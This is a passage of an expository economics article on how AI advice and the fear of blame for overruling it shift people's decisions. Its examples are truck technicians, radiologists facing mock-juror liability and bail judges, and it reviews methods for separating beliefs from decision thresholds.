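McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra losses grow, people become more likely to follow the advice or stay equally likely. They also prove that if the losses grow without limit, mistakes from overruling the advice disappear, because people overrule it only when they are certain. For example, with a threshold of 1/8, the technician ignores "safe" advice only if she puts the risk at 12.5% or less. If her estimates are right, at most one in eight of those decisions turns out badly.

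The organisation's expected loss also rises or stays the same as the extra losses grow, and it can end up higher than with no advice. The signal example shows how large the extra losses must be for that to happen.

| | Plays safe after "safe" advice if H is above | Plays safe after "risky" advice if H is above | Organisation's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Advice, no extra losses | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.188 |
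| Δ_II = 4, Δ_I = 0 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 0.195 |
| Both extra losses 4 | 0.0625 | 0.813 | 0.266 |
| Both extra losses 20 | 0.021 | 0.938 | 0.405 |
| Advice always followed | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

The advice halves the person's expected loss if she simply uses it well. An extra loss of 4 on one side removes very little of that gain. If the two extra losses are equal, they have to reach almost 14, more than four times the loss from the worse mistake, before she would do better without the tool. But in this example the two signals are equally informative. If the machine's signal were much less informative than the person's, smaller penalties would make the advice harmful.

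The last row is worse than the first partly because the machine's cutoff of 0.5 suits a person who also uses her own signal. A machine deciding alone should choose the safe option whenever M is above 0.25, which would reduce the expected loss to 0.375. The best rule for making recommendations therefore differs from the best rule for deciding automatically, so a tool built to inform people can perform badly if they just obey it.

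Advice that adds no extra losses cannot hurt someone who understands it correctly. She could always ignore it and decide as before, so she changes her decision only when doing so lowers the expected loss. Advice can hurt her if she misreads it, like the technician who counted a high coolant temperature twice. Even if she understands it perfectly, it can hurt her when she fears the consequences of ignoring it.

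The extra loss does more damage when the decision is hard. Someone whose own information tells her the right answer won't make a mistake, so the extra loss doesn't affect her. But when a mistake is likely whatever she does, she can come to care mainly about agreeing with the machine. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect a stronger effect on people with little experience or little information about the case.

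### Implied advice and the cost of an override

Many tools show only a score, but people may still read it as advice. A doctor may take a high risk score as a recommendation to order a test, and expect more trouble if she skips the test and the patient turns out to be ill.

McLaughlin and Spiess consider a case where both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 and the chance of a bad outcome is the average of H and M. The person knows H and the score gives her M, so she should take the risk if H + M is at most 1. Suppose she reads any score above 50% as advice to play safe, and a mistake made against this advice feels twice as bad. At a score of 49.5%, she takes the risk if H is at most 0.51. At 50.5%, she takes it only if H is at most 0.16, although the correct cutoff is 0.49. The two scores carry almost the same information but lead to very different decisions. If the extra loss instead grew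 in proportion to the score, her caution would increase gradually.

Some workplaces also make overrides costly whether or not they turn out well, for example by requiring a written justification. If ignoring an alert always costs the technician an amount d, her threshold for repair is

(c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II),

or zero if d is larger than c_I. A form that she would pay $100 to avoid lowers it from 12% to 10%. At $600 it reaches zero, and beyond that she would repair even a truck she knows is sound. The main model never predicts this, because a person who is certain of being right has no mistake to fear.

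### Audits, blame and loss aversion

In many organisations the extra loss comes from the review that follows a bad outcome, when the reviewer finds that someone ignored a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that doctors facing a malpractice claim have to show that they kept to accepted norms of practice, which is harder if they departed from a recommended procedure. A hiring manager can more easily explain a poor appointment if the candidate did well on the pre-employment assessment. Reviewers assess judges on their written reasoning and are not supposed to consider how cases turned out, but they often know the outcomes, and this may influence their view of the reasoning.

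*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently on patients' images. A lawyer could later see which findings a radiologist disregarded. The paper cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52%.

Since blame tends to fall on missed problems, Δ_II, the extra loss for taking a risk against "safe" advice, is often larger than Δ_I.

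A decision-maker can also feel an extra loss when nobody is watching. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people judge results against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess treat the result of following the advice as that reference point.

Suppose the technician weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains, and let p be the probability that the truck breaks down without a repair. If she follows an alert, she ends up at her reference point. If she ignores it and the truck keeps running, she is $600 ahead. If it breaks down, she is $4,400 behind, which feels like $8,800. She ignores the alert only if p × 8,800 is no more than (1 − p) × 600, so her threshold for repair is 600/9,400, or 6.4%. After advice to leave the truck alone, a needless $600 repair feels like a $1,200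 loss, while a repair that prevents a breakdown is a $4,400 gain, so her threshold is 1,200/5,600, or 21.4%. When p is between 6.4% and 21.4%, she does whatever the tool recommends.

In general, if losses count λ times as much as gains, this behaviour matches the main model with

Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II.

The more serious mistake therefore carries the larger extra loss. If missing a problem is worse than taking a needless precaution, loss aversion and fear of blame both affect people most strongly when they ignore a warning.

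### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule an AI

Legal liability is the easiest of these pressures to measure, because researchers can show different people the same medical mistake and change only what the AI found. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes one such experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, four of which involved an AI.

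| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed it, with no mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |
| Both missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. If each of these shares were the chance of losing a $1 million case, the mistake would cost $560,000 on average without AI and almost $750,000 if she had overruled a correct AI. The difference of nearly $190,000 is part of Δ_II. A radiologist who expects this difference should call a doubtful scan abnormal more readily once the AI has flagged it, even if she has already used the flag to judge how likely a bleed is.

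The participants knew the AI had been right, so their answers reflect the penalty for overruling a correct warning. They didn't judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through needless treatment. The experiment measured jurors' reactions, which affect radiologists' decisions only if radiologists expect them.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's advice and the doctor's response separately. In the case they presented, a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after a doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The 2,808 people in the analysis included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on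 medical experts, whereas American courts use lay juries. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
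| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues report that doctors looked less reasonable if they rejected advice to give the standard dose, but that accepting or rejecting advice to give a nonstandard dose made no real difference. A doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so these comparisons combine the effect of rejecting the advice with the effect of the dose given. They therefore don't establish that going against an AI matters only when it recommends ordinary care.

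Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the advice. Among US laypeople, going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 0.42 points at either dose, and departing from standard care lowered it by another 0.29. When the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, the two effects largely cancel, because the doctor must depart from either the AI's advice or standard care. The German results are less consistent. Among physicians, only the 0.76-point difference at the nonstandard dose was statistically significant, and among laypeople only the 0.30-point difference at the standard dose was. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so most groups leaned towards finding the doctor's decision defensible even when it went against the advice.

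The penalty also seems to depend on how carefully the doctor appears to have worked. In a further experiment by Bernstein's group, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage (Penn State, *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). According to AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did if the radiologist had read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, though the comparison is loose because the participants and instructions differed. This suggests that jurors punish apparent carelessness about a warning at least as much as disagreement with it.

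### Penalty and cover

An AI's advice can make a mistake feel worse when the person decided against it, which creates a penalty. It can also make a mistake feel less bad when the decision matched the advice, which gives the person cover. McLaughlin and Spiess model only the penalty, because they assume that a mistake made in line with the advice feels just as bad as one made without any advice.

The brain bleed experiment measured both the penalty for rejecting an AI's advice and the protection from following it. Compared with a radiologist working without AI, a radiologist who overruled a correct AI faced a penalty of nearly 19 percentage points. If the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist gained about 6 points of protection, or about 23 if jurors learned the AI's error rate. Tacconelli and colleagues had no version without an AI, so we cannot tell how much of their 0.42 points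 came from each effect.

In the truck fleet, the penalty for ignoring an alert and the cover from having no alert move the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose that before the company buys the tool, any breakdown costs it $5,000 and leads to questions from the manager that the technician would pay $3,000 to avoid. Once the tool is running, the manager questions her more harshly if she ignored an alert, and she would pay $5,000 to avoid that. If there was no alert, she can show the manager that, and the questions stop.

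| | A breakdown feels like | Threshold for a $600 repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $8,000 | 7.5% |
| With the tool, after an alert | $10,000 | 6% |
| With the tool, no alert | $5,000 | 12% |

She used to repair a truck with a perceived risk of 9% and leave one at 7% alone. Now she repairs either truck only if there is an alert. This can happen even if her risk estimates haven't changed.

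Cover could easily matter more than the penalty, since it applies to far more trucks. In the fleet that Harris and Yellen studied, serious alerts appeared in only about 2.6% of truck-weeks. A technician there could become more nervous about every truck with an alert and still order fewer repairs overall. Albright attributes judges' response to bail recommendations to reduced liability, which is also a form of cover.

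When observers judge a selfish act, they seem to let an AI adviser take about as much of the blame as a human adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested how observers divide responsibility between an adviser and the person who takes the advice. When people behaved selfishly on advice, observers gave human advisers an average responsibility score of 37.8 and AI advisers an average of 35.7. Observers did not punish people any less for following a human than for following an AI.

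People who use the tools are less sure that the tools protect them from blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility if an AI system caused harm, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, and a support system that narrowed their choice of actions did not change how responsible they held the AI or its developer. A supervisor who accepts "the system showed nothing" as an excuse offers more dependable protection, because the operator can learn from experience whether the excuse works.

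### When a shifted threshold improves decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess call the extra obedience in their model unambiguously inefficient. This follows from their assumption that the person and the organisation agreed on how bad each kind of mistake was before the advice arrived. In that case, the person's decision threshold was already right, so any shift moves it away from the right level.

Before the tool arrived, the technician in the last table repaired trucks when their risk exceeded 7.5%, although her company's costs justified a threshold of 12%. Because she can now blame the tool if a truck fails, she stops repairing trucks that have no alert and a true risk of 9%. The company saves $15,000 for every 100 of these trucks, even if the absence of an alert gave her no information about them.

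When the tool issues an alert, it makes her decisions worse. For 100 trucks with alerts and a true risk of 7%, she used to do nothing, and the seven breakdowns cost $35,000. Now she repairs all 100 for $60,000. Whether the company gains overall depends on how many trucks fall into each range, but a gain is more likely because alerts are rare.

The cover that a clean screen gives her can also lead her to accept too much risk. If it lets her stop worrying about stranded drivers and lost customers as well, a breakdown might feel like a loss of only $3,000, and her threshold for repair would rise to 20%. She would then leave a truck with a 15% risk on the road, avoiding a $600 repair but accepting an expected breakdown cost of $750.

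A penalty can also correct excessive caution if it applies to the right mistake. In the signal example, suppose a bad outcome counts as a loss of 7 for the person but 3 for the organisation. After "risky" advice she plays safe too often, and those cases contribute 0.102 to the organisation's expected loss. Adding a loss of 4/3 for needless caution brings her threshold back to 1/4 and reduces the contribution to 0.094, the lowest possible. A larger penalty would move her threshold too far, and a penalty for ignoring "safe" advice would make her even more cautious. To use blame in this way, an organisation therefore has to know which mistake its staff already fear too much.

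The model also takes people's information as fixed. A technician who expects to defend an override might inspect the engine more thoroughly first, and the better inspection could improve her decisions by more than the distortion worsens them. The jurors in effect rewarded this kind of care when they were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice. But if the technician can avoid blame only by agreeing with the algorithm, she has no reason to inspect more thoroughly.

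Whether a shift is harmful also depends on whose losses count. McLaughlin and Spiess note that an organisation might treat its staff's extra losses as its own costs. If a hospital pays the damages when its radiologist overrules a correct AI, her defensive choices may save the hospital money but may still be bad for patients, who undergo the extra scans and procedures.

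## Why choices alone do not show which of the two changed

A maintenance log can't show whether an alert changed a technician's perceived risk or her threshold for making a repair, because many combinations of the two lead to the same repairs.

### The same choices from different causes

Real technicians don't follow the threshold rule perfectly, so suppose that the chance of a repair depends on the gap between perceived risk p and the threshold t:

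chance of repair = F(p − t),

where F is any function that rises with the gap. If we add the same amount k to both her perceived risk and her threshold, the chance becomes

F((p + k) − (t + k)) = F(p − t).

Adding the same amount, k, to a person's risk estimates and to the threshold at which they act leaves every choice unchanged. For example, a technician who overestimates every risk by five points, but also sets the threshold for acting five points higher, makes the same choices as a colleague who does neither.

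For the truck with a 9% perceived risk and a 12% threshold, the gap is −3 points. After an alert, the technician behaves as if the gap were +3 points. At least three explanations are consistent with this change in behavior.

| What the alert changed | Perceived risk | Threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her estimate | 15% | 12% | +3 points |
| Both | 12% | 9% | +3 points |
| Only the felt cost of a breakdown | 9% | 6% | +3 points |

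More data of the same kind doesn't help, because k cancels within each group even if it differs between old and new trucks, or between weeks with and without an alert.

Research on discrimination has the same difficulty. A judge who releases fewer Black defendants than white defendants of equal risk may be prejudiced or hold a mistaken stereotype about risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) therefore measured discrimination in New York bail decisions without trying to separate its sources. They attribute more than two-thirds of the average gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to discrimination.

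### Private information and missing outcomes

Suppose a technician takes no action on a truck even though the alert puts its risk well above the company's threshold. She may have misread the alert, or she may mind a breakdown less than the company does. Or she may know that the alert is wrong because a colleague replaced a faulty sensor the day before. A researcher who sees only her choice will record the same override in all three cases.

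Outcomes help a little. If the tool is well calibrated and the trucks she overrules it on break down much less often than it predicted, she probably had information that the prediction left out. But when someone takes the precaution, we can't observe what would have happened without it, such as whether a repaired truck would have broken down or a detained defendant would have missed court.

Researchers mainly get around these problems by asking people for probability estimates, changing something other than the risk information, or comparing choices with a nearly complete record of what the person saw.

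### Asking for a probability

A researcher can ask the technician how likely a breakdown is, separately from whether she will repair the truck. If her answer rises from 9% to 15% after an alert, and she has always repaired trucks when she put the risk above about 12%, the new estimate explains the repair. This assumes that she acts on the number she reports. She might overstate the risk to justify a repair she wants because she fears blame, or the question might make her think harder than usual.

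Many surveys ask for a single predicted value, such as next year's inflation rate. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, points out that the answer depends on two unknowns: how likely the person thinks each outcome is, and how much they mind errors of different sizes. Someone who wants to minimise the average squared error should predict the mean of their beliefs. To minimise the average absolute error, they should predict the median, and to maximise the chance of being exactly right, they should predict the mode (the most likely value).

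Dietvorst ran 16 studies with members of the public to find out which value people choose when they make a prediction. In one, about 250 people saw how many of the five petals had spots on each of 35 flowers. The mean was 3.2, the median 4 and the mode 5. When they predicted the number for the next flower, 68% answered within half a petal of 5. In another study, a flight had most often left at 6:10 but on average left after 6:18, and 41% predicted a time within half a minute of 6:10. People who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the mode, so confusion doesn't seem to be the reason.

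A possible explanation comes from how participants rated errors. On a nine-point scale of happiness with a prediction, ratings fell by 2.3 points when the prediction was off by one petal instead of exactly right, and by less than one point for each further petal. For a bet on a die, ratings fell by 5.25 points for the first step away from the right answer and by at most 0.2 for each later step. Dietvorst calls this diminishing sensitivity to error. People who feel this way will accept a larger average error for a better chance of being exactly right.

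A real change in belief can go unnoticed when people predict the most likely outcome rather than the average. Suppose a technician thinks a truck has a 10% chance of spending ten days off the road next month, and otherwise won't miss a day. An alert raises her estimate of that chance to 40%. The average number of days she expects the truck to miss rises from one to four, but the most likely number is still zero, so she may predict zero both times. A researcher who treats her predictions as averages would conclude that her beliefs hadn't changed and wrongly attribute any extra repairs to a change in her preferences.

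The economist PJ Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking for the probability of one event, such as a randomly chosen person cooperating, because that belief is a single number. A researcher would ask the technician how likely this truck is to break down this week.

### Paying for honest answers

Economists often pay people for accurate probabilities, using a formula called a scoring rule. The quadratic scoring rule pays a share 1 − (1 − q)² of a prize if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability. If the person believes the probability is p, she expects to receive a share of

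1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report. It is zero when q equals p, so she expects to earn most by being honest.

A risk-averse person might still move her report towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, removed this motive by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. She can then only win or not win, so if she wants the highest overall chance of winning, her best report is the honest one, however much she dislikes risk.

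Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this works in practice. They told students the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, then asked them to report it. The prize was $8. The first three columns below show the payments, and the last shows the overall chance of winning when the true probability of red is 80%.

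| Reported chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Although the students had been told the right answer, 41.5% of their reports were wrong when they saw figures showing how each report affected their chances of winning. When the researchers told them only that honesty gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% were wrong. The wrong reports also tended towards 50% when the figures were shown.

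The table shows why someone might be tempted to report a probability closer to 50%. Moving from 80% to 70% lowers the chance of the prize by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue, while the overall chance falls by only one point. Some students said they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

The temptation to misreport is greatest for rare events such as breakdowns. A technician who believes the risk is 1% but reports 11% raises her chance of the prize from 2% to 21% if the truck fails. If it doesn't fail, her chance drops only from 99.99% to 98.79%. The researcher would then conclude that her belief is just below a 12% threshold, when she actually believes the risk is 1%.

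Such errors can make an effect of beliefs look like an effect of preferences. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they withheld the payment figures, men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain the difference in entry. When they displayed the figures, the gap in reported confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped to explain the difference. A researcher who had only the second set of answers might conclude that men enter more often because they like competing more.

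Unpaid questions avoid this temptation and may be good enough. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that two paid methods, including the binarized rule, took significantly more mental effort than simply asking. But some of the pull towards the middle may remain without payment. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found this pull even among people who understood the true distribution, and they ruled out the payment rule and hedging as causes.

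### Keeping the risk information fixed

Researchers can also keep the evidence about risk the same and change something else. If a company stops auditing ignored alerts, but its technicians keep seeing the same alerts and sensor data, p should stay the same and any change in repairs should come from t. In an experiment, researchers can show two groups the same risk score and give only one group a recommendation as well. Kentucky's 2011 bail law created a similar comparison by adding advice to scores that didn't change.

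This approach assumes that the change gives judges no new information about risk. A judge might take new advice to release moderate-risk defendants as a sign that they return to court more often than she had thought, which would change p as well as t. The advice might also draw her attention to a score that she used to ignore. An experimenter can reduce the first problem by explaining exactly how the tool turns scores into advice, and can check for both by asking judges to estimate probabilities as well as make decisions.

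A sharper test would use alerts that the technician knows are random. Their likelihood ratio is one, so they should not change her estimate. If she still repairs more trucks after such alerts, fear of ignoring them is a likely cause. But the test wouldn't show how much of her response to a real alert comes from fear and how much from the information the alert provides.

### Seeing what the person saw

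When people work mainly from recorded data, as the truck technicians did, a researcher may be able to reconstruct nearly everything they knew. The researcher then needs something that affects the cost of acting but not the risk, such as the price of a repair.

Suppose a technician repairs one type of truck whenever the price is below $450 and another whenever it is below $900. Each cutoff equals her perceived risk of a breakdown multiplied by the cost she assigns to a breakdown, so she thinks the second type is twice as risky as the first. But the perceived risks could be 9% and 18% with an assigned cost of $5,000, or 4.5% and 9% with an assigned cost of $10,000. To tell which, a researcher needs a further assumption, such as that the technician's risk estimates are right on average.

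Suppose the company then installs a tool. If both break-even prices rise by 60%, either a higher felt cost or a higher estimate of every truck's risk could explain it. If one price falls to $300 and the other rises to $1,050, her view of the trucks' relative risks must have changed, because the same felt cost multiplies both risks. This comparison works only among trucks with the same alert status, since ignoring an alert may bring additional blame. It also fails if the price indicates risk, for example if repairs cost more in cold months, when engines fail more often.

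### Testing for misranked cases

Researchers studying courts can't see everything a judge sees. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for the judge having any amount of private information. It requires data on the recorded facts of each case, whether the judge released the defendant, and whether each released defendant came to court.

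The test relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some facts affect the decision in only one way. Repair prices had to affect costs but not risk. Here the researcher needs facts that affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much she minds each mistake, such as earlier missed hearings. Other facts, such as age, may affect both, and the judge can have a different threshold for each age group.

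Consider defendants of the same age group, who all face the same threshold t. If the judge's estimates are accurate, she releases people whose risk is at most t and detains those whose risk is at least t. The average risk must therefore be at most t in every group she releases and at least t in every group she detains. So

highest rate of missed hearings among released groups ≤ t ≤ lowest rate among detained groups.

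If a group of defendants the judge released turns out to be riskier than a group she detained, she has ranked the cases wrongly, because no risk threshold can explain her decisions, even if she had private information.

Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done, so Rambachan sets an upper limit on their risk by comparing judges. New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95% of people with clean records, and 8% of the whole group are released and miss court. If all of the detained 5% would also have missed court, the rate for the whole group would be 13%, so that is the upper limit. A stricter judge releases 70% of similar people, and 4% of her group are released and miss court. The 30% she detains can account for at most the other 9 percentage points, so at most 30% of them would have missed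 court. If 38% of the people with long records whom she released missed court, she fails the test.

Rambachan proves that the test can't detect a mistake without both assumptions. If every recorded fact may affect the judge's preferences, she can have a separate threshold for each kind of defendant, which can explain almost any pattern of decisions. Without a limit on the risk of detained defendants, the researcher can't rule out that the judge somehow knew all of them would abscond.

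A judge can pass the test even if her beliefs are inaccurate, and she may fail it because the exclusion restriction is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances that judges learn about in court but that are missing from the data. If these circumstances make defendants more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them, the judge may release risky defendants out of sympathy and appear to have misjudged their risk.

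The method can also estimate whether a judge exaggerates or understates differences in risk, but not how high her risk estimates are overall. Suppose two groups have true risks of 80% and 20%, or odds of 4 and 1/4. One judge believes the risks are 67% and 33%, or odds of 2 and 1/2. Another believes they are 75% and 43%, or odds of 3 and 3/4. Both judges think the first group's odds are four times the second's, when they are really 16 times as high, so both understate the difference to the same degree. But the second judge's odds are 1.5 times the first judge's for both groups. If the odds at her threshold are also 1.5 times as high, the two judges will make the same choices, just as the technicians did when k cancelled.

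### Bail decisions in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest bail judges in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They heard 243,118 cases, at least 5,000 each, and released about 74% of defendants.

Dividing defendants by the recorded facts left an average of only about four cases per type, so Rambachan trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort cases into ten bands of predicted risk. The model had an AUC of 0.69. The test then checked whether released defendants in the five highest-risk bands missed court at a higher rate than detained defendants in the five lowest-risk bands could have.

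| What may affect the judge's costs | Judges who failed | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No facts about the defendant | 12 of 25 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and felony charge | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

The correction keeps the chance of wrongly failing even one judge at 5%. Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The judges responded too little to the difference between the lowest and highest risk bands where the estimates were precise enough to tell. Every judge's largest error involved the two lowest or two highest bands, and most of these errors involved Black defendants.

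Judges may care about new crimes as well as missed hearings, so Rambachan and Ludwig repeated the test with missed hearings, non-violent arrests and violent arrests as separate outcomes, which each judge could weigh as she liked. At least 20% of judges still failed. When they counted any missed hearing or new arrest as a single outcome, at least 64% failed. They caution that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so current judges may behave differently.

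The judges also seemed to have useful information that the model lacked. Rambachan simulated letting an algorithm decide in place of the judges who failed the test. Replacing them in all cases could make the estimated results worse, depending on how much weight needless detention received. Replacing them only in the lowest and highest risk bands never did worse than the judges, and in some cases did up to 20% better.

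These results concern errors in judges' beliefs, not the effect of a new tool. A researcher could run the test before and after a tool arrives to see whether misranking becomes less common. But if judges fear blame for going against a recommendation, every fact that helps determine the recommendation affects the blame they expect as well as their risk estimates, which violates the exclusion restriction. The researcher would then have to compare only defendants with the same recommendation.

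### The three strategies compared

| Strategy | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for probabilities separately from actions | Perceived risk, and from it the threshold that fits the person's choices | Reports may differ from the beliefs people act on, and payment can distort them |
| Fix the risk information and vary something else | The effect of that change on the threshold | The change may itself alter beliefs about risk |
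| Reconstruct what the person saw and use exclusion restrictions | Differences in perceived risk between cases, and some systematic errors | The data can't confirm the restrictions, and the level of belief needs a further assumption |

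## Truck repairs before and after a breakdown predictor

The truck fleet's records cover nearly everything technicians knew about a truck when they decided whether to repair it. Harris and Yellen used these records to estimate the breakdown risk that technicians perceived and the level of risk at which they made repairs, before and after the company bought a breakdown predictor.

### The fleet and the tool

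The company makes consumer goods and delivers them across the United States in its own trucks. In March 2020 it bought a tool that searches each truck's sensor readings and fault codes for signs that a component is about to fail. The tool has separate alerts for different problems, and the managers in charge of it rated the severity of each type. For example, they rated cylinder head failure as high and a coolant leak as medium.

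These data, which technicians could already see, helped predict breakdowns. A machine-learning model that Harris and Yellen trained on them ranked trucks by breakdown risk with an AUC of 0.78.

The study compares truck repairs before the tool was introduced, from September 2019 to March 2020, with repairs from March 2021 to November 2022, leaving out the tool's first year. It counts repairs that technicians chose to make and excludes scheduled maintenance. The data cover about 700 trucks and include 1.3 billion sensor measurements, 8.3 million fault codes and nearly 3,000 alerts. Only 4,406 of the 21,331 truck-weeks come from before the tool, because the company usually keeps no more than six months of sensor data.

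### What the repair records show

Technicians might have repaired many of the trucks with alerts anyway, since they could see the same warning signs. To account for this, the researchers trained another model to reproduce the tool's alerts from the truck data, which it did almost perfectly. They then used it to estimate which trucks would have had alerts in the period before the tool existed.

Before technicians had the tool, a truck's chance of an engine repair rose by 8.3 percentage points in a week when the tool would have issued a high-severity alert, compared with the week before. Once technicians could see the alerts, the chance rose by 26.3 points. The 18-point difference is the estimated effect of the alert, which is large given that technicians repaired about 10.5% of trucks in an average week. Medium-severity alerts, which predicted breakdowns less well, had an estimated effect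 of 5 points.

Even so, only 36.6% of trucks with a high-severity alert had a repair that week. The technicians may have had good reasons not to repair the others, such as an expensive repair or a full workshop. They may also have missed or misunderstood the alerts.

Across the whole fleet, the tool seemed to make no difference.

| | Before the tool | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Truck-weeks with a repair | 10.8% | −0.3 points |
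| Truck-weeks with a breakdown | 1.4% | +0.3 points |
| Average recorded cost of a repair | $599 | +$128 |
| Open work orders per truck | | +12% |

The changes in repairs and breakdowns are small enough to be due to chance, but the changes in the last two rows are not. Repairs became more expensive and workshops busier, which should have made technicians slower to repair trucks with or without the new tool. The researchers therefore needed a model of the decision to separate the tool's effect from that of higher costs.

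### Reading beliefs from repairs

The model uses the threshold rule. Perceived risk, ρ(x), depends on x, the data about the truck. The threshold has a part that depends on the truck and on workshop conditions w, written g(w, x), and a random part ε for things the researchers can't see, such as a missing spare part. The chance of a repair is then

Λ(θ × [ρ(x) − g(w, x)]),

where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The number θ is larger when the random part varies less. With the researchers' estimate for the earlier period, θ = 25.4, a technician whose perceived risk is five points above g repairs the truck 78% of the time, and one whose perceived risk is five points below g repairs it 22% of the time.

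Since choices depend only on this gap, the model needs three assumptions to separate beliefs from thresholds.

- **No private information about risk.** A technician may know things about costs that the researchers don't, but nothing about breakdown risk that isn't in the truck data.
- **An exclusion restriction.** Workshop conditions, such as a backlog of work, affect the threshold but not perceived risk. The truck data affect perceived risk, and affect the threshold only through the labour and materials in the company's accounts.
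- **A fixed level and scale.** Technicians' beliefs are right on average across the fleet, and there is at least one truck condition in which they see no risk at all.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the third assumption affects the estimates. Suppose that, after allowing for workshop conditions, the repairs imply an average z of −1.9 across the fleet and −2.3 for the trucks that technicians consider safest. If perceived risk is zero for the safest trucks and averages 1.43% across the fleet, then a difference of 0.4 in z corresponds to 1.43 percentage points of risk. That makes θ about 28 and the threshold 2.3/28, or 8.2%. If technicians instead believed that the average risk was twice as high, the same repairs would imply a θ of 14 and a threshold of 16.4%.

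Doubling every perceived risk doesn't change the ranking of trucks, so the AUC of technicians' beliefs depends only on the first two assumptions. The thresholds and dollar figures depend on all three. Under the model, technicians can be badly wrong about any particular truck. They can also dislike risk or care about different costs than the company, which has given awards in the past to technicians whose vehicles do well.

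The researchers had more than 2,000 variables describing each truck, too many to include in the model, so they kept the 20 that best predicted repairs. They also left out sensor readings from the week of the decision, because the repair itself can change them. If a technician tops up the coolant during a repair, for example, the new reading could look like the cause of the repair. But leaving these readings out makes a technician who acts at once on today's reading look less responsive than she is.

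### Why the model looks ahead

A repair this week also makes the truck less likely to need one next week. If the model ignored this benefit, it would misrepresent technicians who take it into account.

Harris and Yellen assume that a repair resets the engine, so that its condition afterwards doesn't depend on how worn it was before. Mileage, weather and the workshop's backlog carry on as they would have anyway. It follows that a repair next week would leave the truck in the same state whatever the technician does today. Today's choice matters for the future only through how badly the truck will need a repair next week, which shows up in q, the chance that it gets one. As a share of the cost of a breakdown, the future benefit of repairing now is approximately

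(1/θ) × (expected log q if she waits − expected log q if she repairs).

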